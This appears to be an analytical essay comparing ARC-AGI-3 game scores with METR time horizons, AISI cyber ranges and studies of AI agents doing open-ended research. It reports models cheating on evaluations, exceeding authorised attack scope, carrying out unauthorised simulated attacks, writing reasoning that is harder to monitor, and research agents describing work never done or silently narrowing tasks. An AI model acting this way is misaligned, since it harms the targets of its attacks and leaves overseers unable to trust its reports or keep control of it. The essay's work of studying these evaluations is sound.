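The entries vary in quality. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure after correcting a statistical mistake, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Astra's horizon of a work week is a second-hand figure from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. It isn't strictly comparable with the earlier horizons because METR had added much longer tasks by then. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An earlier report, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, gave 2 in 10.

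Even so, the spring results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ARC-AGI-3 scores predict how well a model works independently. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also solved five of AISI's six longest single tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert more than eight hours. The same model scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games members of the public finish in under half an hour. Using that score to predict how far GPT-5.5 would get in a simulated network would have given a badly wrong answer.

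The table contains too little data to quantify the relationship. Only three models have both an ARC-AGI-3 score and a time horizon, and METR doesn't endorse the time horizon for Sol. Three models have attempted Zero Energy, and two of those come from the same line. Five models with comparable scores on both tests would allow a rank correlation, but two unrelated tests would still rank five models in the same order by chance one time in 120.

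A second difficulty is that newer models are better at almost everything, as Epoch AI notes about its own data. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank the same way on nearly any benchmark. Two scores that both rose during 2026 would correlate even if they measured unrelated abilities, and adding more pairs would not change that.

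### Two models from the same month

The best way to avoid this problem is to compare models released at about the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out about two weeks apart in July, and ARC Prize tested both with the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists both models' results on many other tests, alongside Astra's. The ARC-AGI-3 figures below are from ARC Prize because OpenAI's table puts Astra's Provider Adapter score next to the other two models' Standard scores.

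| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | Unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer work by typed commands | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Professional workflows | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
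| ExploitGym | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 22.0% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 12.5% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It was also clearly ahead on the two tests of general computer and office work, level on software engineering, and behind in mathematics and on both cyber tests. The game scores therefore matched the models' ranking on ordinary agent work fairly well, but they were poorly suited to showing a cyber evaluator which model was the more capable attacker.

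The SRE-Bench results are hard to reconcile with the adaptation view. Working out what an unknown program does, with no description of it, seems similar to working out an unknown game, yet Sol scored more than four times as high as Opus 5. One possible explanation is that Opus 5 refused some of the cyber tasks. OpenAI ran its own models on ExploitGym without production safeguards, and if Anthropic's safeguards were active, the comparison understates what Opus 5 can do. OpenAI also chose the tests.

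### Two separate abilities

One interpretation is that learning an unfamiliar environment and carrying out long, familiar work are different skills. The spring results support this, as does MirrorCode, a project Epoch AI ran with METR. It gives a model weeks to rebuild an existing program from scratch, and some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best model's score at 56% in early July, when the highest official ARC-AGI-3 score was 1.5%.

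The step from Sol to Astra suggests the opposite. Astra scored about the same as Sol on LifeSciBench (60.3% against 59.9%, according to OpenAI) and on an index of general ability by the firm Artificial Analysis (61.2 against 60.9). Its large gains came on tests with many steps and many chances to fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested both models, describes CyScenarioBench, which covers planning, adaptation and recovery from failures along the way. The average success rate on that benchmark rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra.

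Zero Energy fits the same pattern. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol never solved the range, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen in any earlier range. ARC Prize says its games require very similar behaviour.

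The two abilities may be partly separate, and an adaptation score may matter more as a task becomes less familiar. The Last Ones has planted weaknesses and no active defences, so a model that knows common attack techniques can get through most of it by recognising them. Zero Energy contains much less that a model could recognise. If so, ARC-AGI-3 scores should predict success in Zero Energy, the harder range, better than in The Last Ones, and the few available results show this pattern.

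The evidence is thin, though. Astra differs from Sol in many ways besides its skill at games, and Zero Energy had problems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be out of range at the start. The models still had no login credentials, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A Zero Energy result for Opus 5 would be more informative than another for an OpenAI model, because Opus 5 is well ahead of Sol on the games but behind it on the cyber tests.

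### One general ability, registered late

The opposite reading is that a single general ability drives all these results and ARC-AGI-3 scores are just slower to reflect it. There is good evidence for something like a general factor. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. Correlations were nearly as high across fields, such as coding and mathematics, as within them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the combination of benchmarks that best summarises the scores has similar positive weights on nearly all of them and accounts for about half the variation. Balrog, a collection of existing video games, has almost as much weight as tests of science and mathematics, so skill at games is not inherently an exception to this pattern.

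The same article describes two possible explanations for the factor, which would produce about the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and they rise together because developers pay to train all of them at once.

The article also finds a second, smaller pattern that hints at the contingent world. Anthropic's models of the time were better at acting as agents, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from their general level. The pattern was only borderline significant, but the table above shows the same weakness in mathematics for Opus 5.

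Zhou and colleagues, in *ADELE technical blog*, are more sceptical of the whole method. One earlier analysis of language models found three factors, and another found only one. They attribute such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. The method works only if the tests cover all the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people. If a collection of benchmarks contains hardly any tests that, like ARC-AGI-3, require learning in a new environment, no analysis of it can show that such learning is a separate ability.

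Epoch AI's article proposes telling the two worlds apart by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on follow the general factor. In spring 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was about as close to such a benchmark as anyone is likely to get. Tech Jacks Solutions lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 on the index in April, two points behind the leader, but the model scored 0.18% on the games, so general ability evidently didn't carry over in any obvious way. However, every model scored so close to zero that their order was meaningless. By the time the scores had spread out enough to compare, developers had had months in which they could have trained on similar games, so the benchmark may never have been both unfamiliar and informative.

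The claim that squaring delayed the rise can be checked with arithmetic. RHAE averages the squares of an agent's efficiency ratios, and the average of some squares is never less than the square of their average. So if ARC Prize had not squared the ratios, the same play could not have earned more than the square root of the official score:

$$\sqrt{0.0050} \approx 7.1\% \qquad \sqrt{0.0043} \approx 6.6\% \qquad \sqrt{0.0778} \approx 27.9\%$$

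Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would still have scored at most about 7%. Squaring made poor results look dreadful, but it didn't hide good ones.

The cut-off at five times the human number of actions could have hidden more progress. A model might understand every game but play inefficiently. If each new version halved the number of actions it needed, from eight times the human number to four, two and then one, the scores would be 0%, 6.25%, 25% and 100%, and steady progress would look like a sudden leap. ARC Prize's replays suggest that this isn't what happened, since the models of the spring mostly misread the games.

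The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At that pace, it would rise about 2.2 points in the eight weeks between Sol's ARC-AGI-3 result and Astra's. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope in Epoch AI's formula as the grid puzzles, those 2.2 points would have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from Sol's 7.8% to about 12%, but Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

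General progress at the usual rate would explain the rise only if ARC-AGI-3 had a slope about six times as steep as the grid puzzles, or about five times if we first take the square root of both scores. A game that a player either understands or doesn't might produce a steep slope, so this isn't impossible. Astra's general ability may also have improved faster than usual, although the Artificial Analysis figures show no sign of it. The simpler explanation is that something the index barely measures improved, whether that was adaptation, memory or practice at this sort of game.

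### Ability that the harness hid

The tests also differ in how much help a model gets. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. Agents in both METR's and AISI's tests have tools, and the models in AISI's tests built or repaired their own. ARC Prize's Standard harness provides no tools and keeps only a model's own notes. A model could therefore do far worse on ARC-AGI-3's games even if it were equally able in all three settings.

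This certainly happened to some extent, since both Sol and Astra scored much higher with OpenAI's own memory features switched on. If Sol depends more on its earlier reasoning than Opus 5 does, part of the gap between them may have the same cause, which would also weaken the comparison above.

But the harness can't explain the large differences between models that all used the Standard harness. Astra's shorthand suggests that newer models do better partly because they write better notes. Deciding what to write down is a real skill, though, and an agent also needs it when a job is too long to fit in its memory.

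AISI's cyber tests also restricted the models. AISI used a simple harness and allowed only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each of its individual tasks. It says that these limits understate what the models can do, but it keeps them because, without the token cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 therefore did very well on those tasks and very badly on the games, with a poor harness in both cases. A better harness would probably have raised its 0.43% score on the games, but no published result shows by how much.

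### The limits of the yardsticks

Agreement with METR's horizons would be more valuable if the horizons were known to predict performance on real work, but some evidence suggests that they overstate it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data OpenAI has released about its own research. It finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Much real work is messy, and METR itself has found that agents do worse on messy tasks.

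METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly answers the objection by adding tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to the same report.

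ARC-AGI-3 shares this weakness, because a computer can check immediately whether a player has finished a level. Developers can train models much more easily on such problems. Even a perfect match between ARC-AGI-3 scores and time horizons might hold only for problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Capability and respect for limits

METR's three time-horizon estimates for Sol show how a model's propensities can distort a measurement of its capability. METR (2026) reports that Sol cheated, by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three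 estimates robust.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6. Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, however, was about fifteen times as high. Long tasks offer more opportunities for shortcuts than a sealed grid game does, so the two tests may have measured different mixtures of skill and rule-breaking.

In summer 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests at several organisations acted without authorisation against real systems outside those tests. During the same period, the best official ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.78% to 30.16%.

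OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. On this evidence, Astra, which was far better at adapting, was also far better at staying within its limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a different kind of behaviour, with Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had asked the models only to complete a cyber evaluation, used other language models to simulate everything they interacted with, and turned off the classifiers that normally block unauthorised activity.

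Both results can be right. OpenAI may have trained Astra out of one kind of overreach without affecting another, and a model may behave differently in a simulation if it suspects that nothing there is real. A more capable model can also carry an attack further, which may raise the number of violations testers observe even if the model is no more inclined to attack. The two results rule out a simple link between adaptation and good or bad conduct, because ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply from Sol to Astra while one measure of unauthorised behaviour fell to zero and the other rose.

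Astra's zero visible violations in the scope test are weaker evidence of good behavior than the same result would have been for Sol. In June, before Astra's release, METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. That finding doesn't show that Astra hid anything in the scope test.

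## AI agents given unpublished research questions

A computer can check whether an agent has finished a level of ARC-AGI-3 or taken over a simulated network, but it can rarely check whether a research question has been answered. Researchers have to choose a method, decide what evidence would answer the question, and notice when an approach has failed. Such work is *open-ended* because neither the method nor the measure of success is given.

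The risk that AI will speed up its own development and escape human control depends partly on whether agents can investigate unpublished research questions. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

### Shadow evaluations

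Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, criticize the two usual ways to test AI agents that do research. Most tests give an agent a number to improve, such as a model's training speed, so the agent never has to decide what to measure. Other projects submit AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, which is unreliable. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

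Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- **Personas.** Can researchers measure and control a language model's personality traits as positions in a "trait space", by changing the model's weights?
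- **TabPFN.** Can they build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data? It should go off when new data make the predictions materially worse, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each question went to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. The agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for graphics processors, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

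People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, and told the agents to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand about whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, nine had expected it to, as METR's agents often did in 2023.

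The original authors still rejected both papers, giving Personas 2 out of 6 and TabPFN 1. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found its experiments bizarre and its prose so hedged that it hid what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected to its main claim, that no warning signal from inside the model could work. The agent had concluded this after a few such signals failed, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". He also thought the alarm the agent proposed instead repeated published methods.

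The papers contained some minor findings of interest. In one Personas experiment, for instance, training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave harmfully more generally.

### Where the research went wrong

Few of the failures were in engineering. One agent saved an access token in its code repository, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been grounds for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the excess length to *instruction drift*, in which an agent acknowledges a rule at first and later ignores it.

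The agents were much worse at choosing a method. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got encouraging results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. It also picked its five main traits by hand and measured them largely by counting words typical of each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could exaggerate how well the method controlled the trait. The agents did not lack ideas, since both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

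The agents also judged evidence poorly. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. Their AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave the faults and the minor complaints about the same weight. Both agents also cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient reviewer in their final reports. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, it similarly made sweeping changes based on a single example.

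The agents responded differently to small and large surprises. When a second experiment seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But neither agent ever started over. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Both agents answered serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

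Measured against METR's 2023 definition of dangerous autonomy, these agents could recognise a failed strategy but were bad at switching to another. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on early ideas. They also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which Opus 4.8 and two other leading models kept notes over 30 attempts at a complex board game but didn't improve.

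### The second model and the objections

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol did better in one respect, because it found and used a dataset with a real-world change, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial ones. But its experiments were also too small, and it contributed nothing new.

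Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on switching between hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. ARC Prize had seen a similar contrast in its games, where Opus 4.7 settled on a theory too soon and GPT-5.5 didn't commit to any, but the resemblance rests on a handful of runs. The assessment of Sol is also less independent, because Kirgis and colleagues publish the original authors' scores only for the Opus papers.

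Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They could also have favoured their own approach. Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he would leave that remark out of a real review. The study had no human comparison, and a capable researcher with six days and no hints might also have written something that NeurIPS would reject.

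The set-up may also have hurt the agents' performance. They had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. The harness bug made one agent lose its context 14 times and the other five times, although their papers had much the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design and their reading of the logs.

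These objections make it hard to say how much worse the agents were than a competent human. But the objections don't explain why an agent with time and money left would generalise from a few failed tests, so the study is still good evidence that Opus 4.8 has poor research judgement.

### Research by a model that mastered the games

Opus 4.8 and Sol had both done poorly on ARC-AGI-3. A shadow evaluation of a model that scores near 100% there would be the most direct test of whether adaptation in games carries over to research, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest substitute is *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Its nine agents included GPT-6 Astra, which had mastered the games when it could use OpenAI's memory features.

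Ten specialists from US national laboratories prepared 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, according to a report by Inc. Russia. The agents had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes three hurdles that each of the 135 resulting papers had to clear in order:

1. **Integrity.** The reported numbers have to match the agent's records, for example, and the described method has to match its code.
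2. **Completeness.** The agent has to deliver everything the task requires.
3. **Scientific quality.** The work has to meet the standard that a scientist in the field would expect.

No paper passed all three checks, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Eleven of Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, as did 6 of Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed it. According to Inc. Russia, Astra wrote the only complete paper.

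The scoring is harsh, because a paper has to meet every criterion at a hurdle. If a hypothetical agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent criteria, it would meet them all only about one time in five:

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

A score of zero may therefore hide papers that came close. Astra still ranked first when the threshold was 90% of the requirements.

Astra also judged the papers. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research in every case, but with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. Astra is an OpenAI model and might favour OpenAI's models, which makes the ranking hard to interpret. For instance, Claude Opus 5 had easily beaten Sol on the games, but none of Opus 5's papers passed on integrity.

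The weaknesses resemble those Kirgis and colleagues found. Agents often documented a problem instead of solving it, and in 21 cases they narrowed the task without saying so. Astra's median run lasted only 1.3 hours, although it had no time limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and still did poorly, so longer runs did not guarantee better work.

Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in one study, while Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the same model to misrepresent its results. The studies may have applied different standards, since a careless mismatch between a paper and its code can fail an integrity check without any intent to mislead. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or misreported results before they reached the final papers.

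### Problems with a definite answer

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. A leading expert might need about a day for each one. Astra got 98% right at an average cost of under $3 per problem, according to the summary quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026).

According to the Russian report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), physicists first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. Unpublished problems can still be of a familiar type. The problems in this test required known methods, and the models did about as well without the internet, perhaps because they had already learned the relevant formulas.

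The contrast suggests that a model can be excellent at hard, closed problems and still fail at open-ended research. The comparison is imperfect because writing a whole paper takes longer than solving one problem and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A fairer test would use tasks of similar length.

Another study gave agents more freedom to choose their questions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks on broad themes set by people and published one study each. In a blind comparison, their work scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human ones. At least some of the ratings came from language models that read only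 the text, so they may have missed errors in the code. The article doesn't name the models behind the agents, so these results can't be compared with the models' game scores.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic publish self-reported figures on how much of their research is done by AI. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

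OpenAI also reports that over half of *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Agents must therefore have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length unaided, whatever their overall success rate. The figure leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. Researchers could also have intervened because they had changed their minds, not because the agent was stuck.

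High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence about who made the decisions, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence even if the project's code runs to thousands of lines. OpenAI also says directly that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, an AI system leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level, full autonomy, the system would also identify the problem, decide what to do about it and deploy the solution. Claude had not reached that level in any of the work Anthropic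 measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't check.

These figures are compatible with the rejected papers. A company can hand an agent a well-defined task and keep the open-ended decisions for its staff, and research may speed up a great deal that way. How much it speeds up depends on the work that remains. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

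$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Even if AI did three-quarters of the work instantly, research would go only four times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already reached this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If judgement is the slowest part to automate, it will limit the speed-up in the same way. A fourfold speed-up would still be enormous, and it would not require an agent that can do research alone.

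### Users' reports on GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard harness. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz collects users' reactions to the model and concludes that it is very intelligent but has little wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Some of the reports support him. A 30-person team at the company Every tried the model, and none of those who tried it switched back to it. They found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. People with hard, clearly defined problems were happier, including one who finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Opus 5.5. Several users recommended giving Astra narrow tasks under another model's supervision.

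This is commentary, not a controlled test. Users choose whether to post, and they compare the model with whichever one they are used to. Some of them liked its judgement. On a test of professional work that Mowshowitz also cites, Astra's alignment score was four times that of the previous best model, partly because it asked for permission before acting. It also set a record on TasteVal, which is meant to measure judgement about experiments, but Mowshowitz suspects that the benchmark measures something narrower and that some answers may have leaked.

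If the complaints are right, they cast doubt on ARC Prize's claim that its games make the same demands as real-world tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the unstated goal of every game, but the goal never changes, and a game confirms a correct guess by ending the level. Someone who asks for software may not know exactly what they want until they see a draft, and an agent that guesses wrong may not find out until it has finished.
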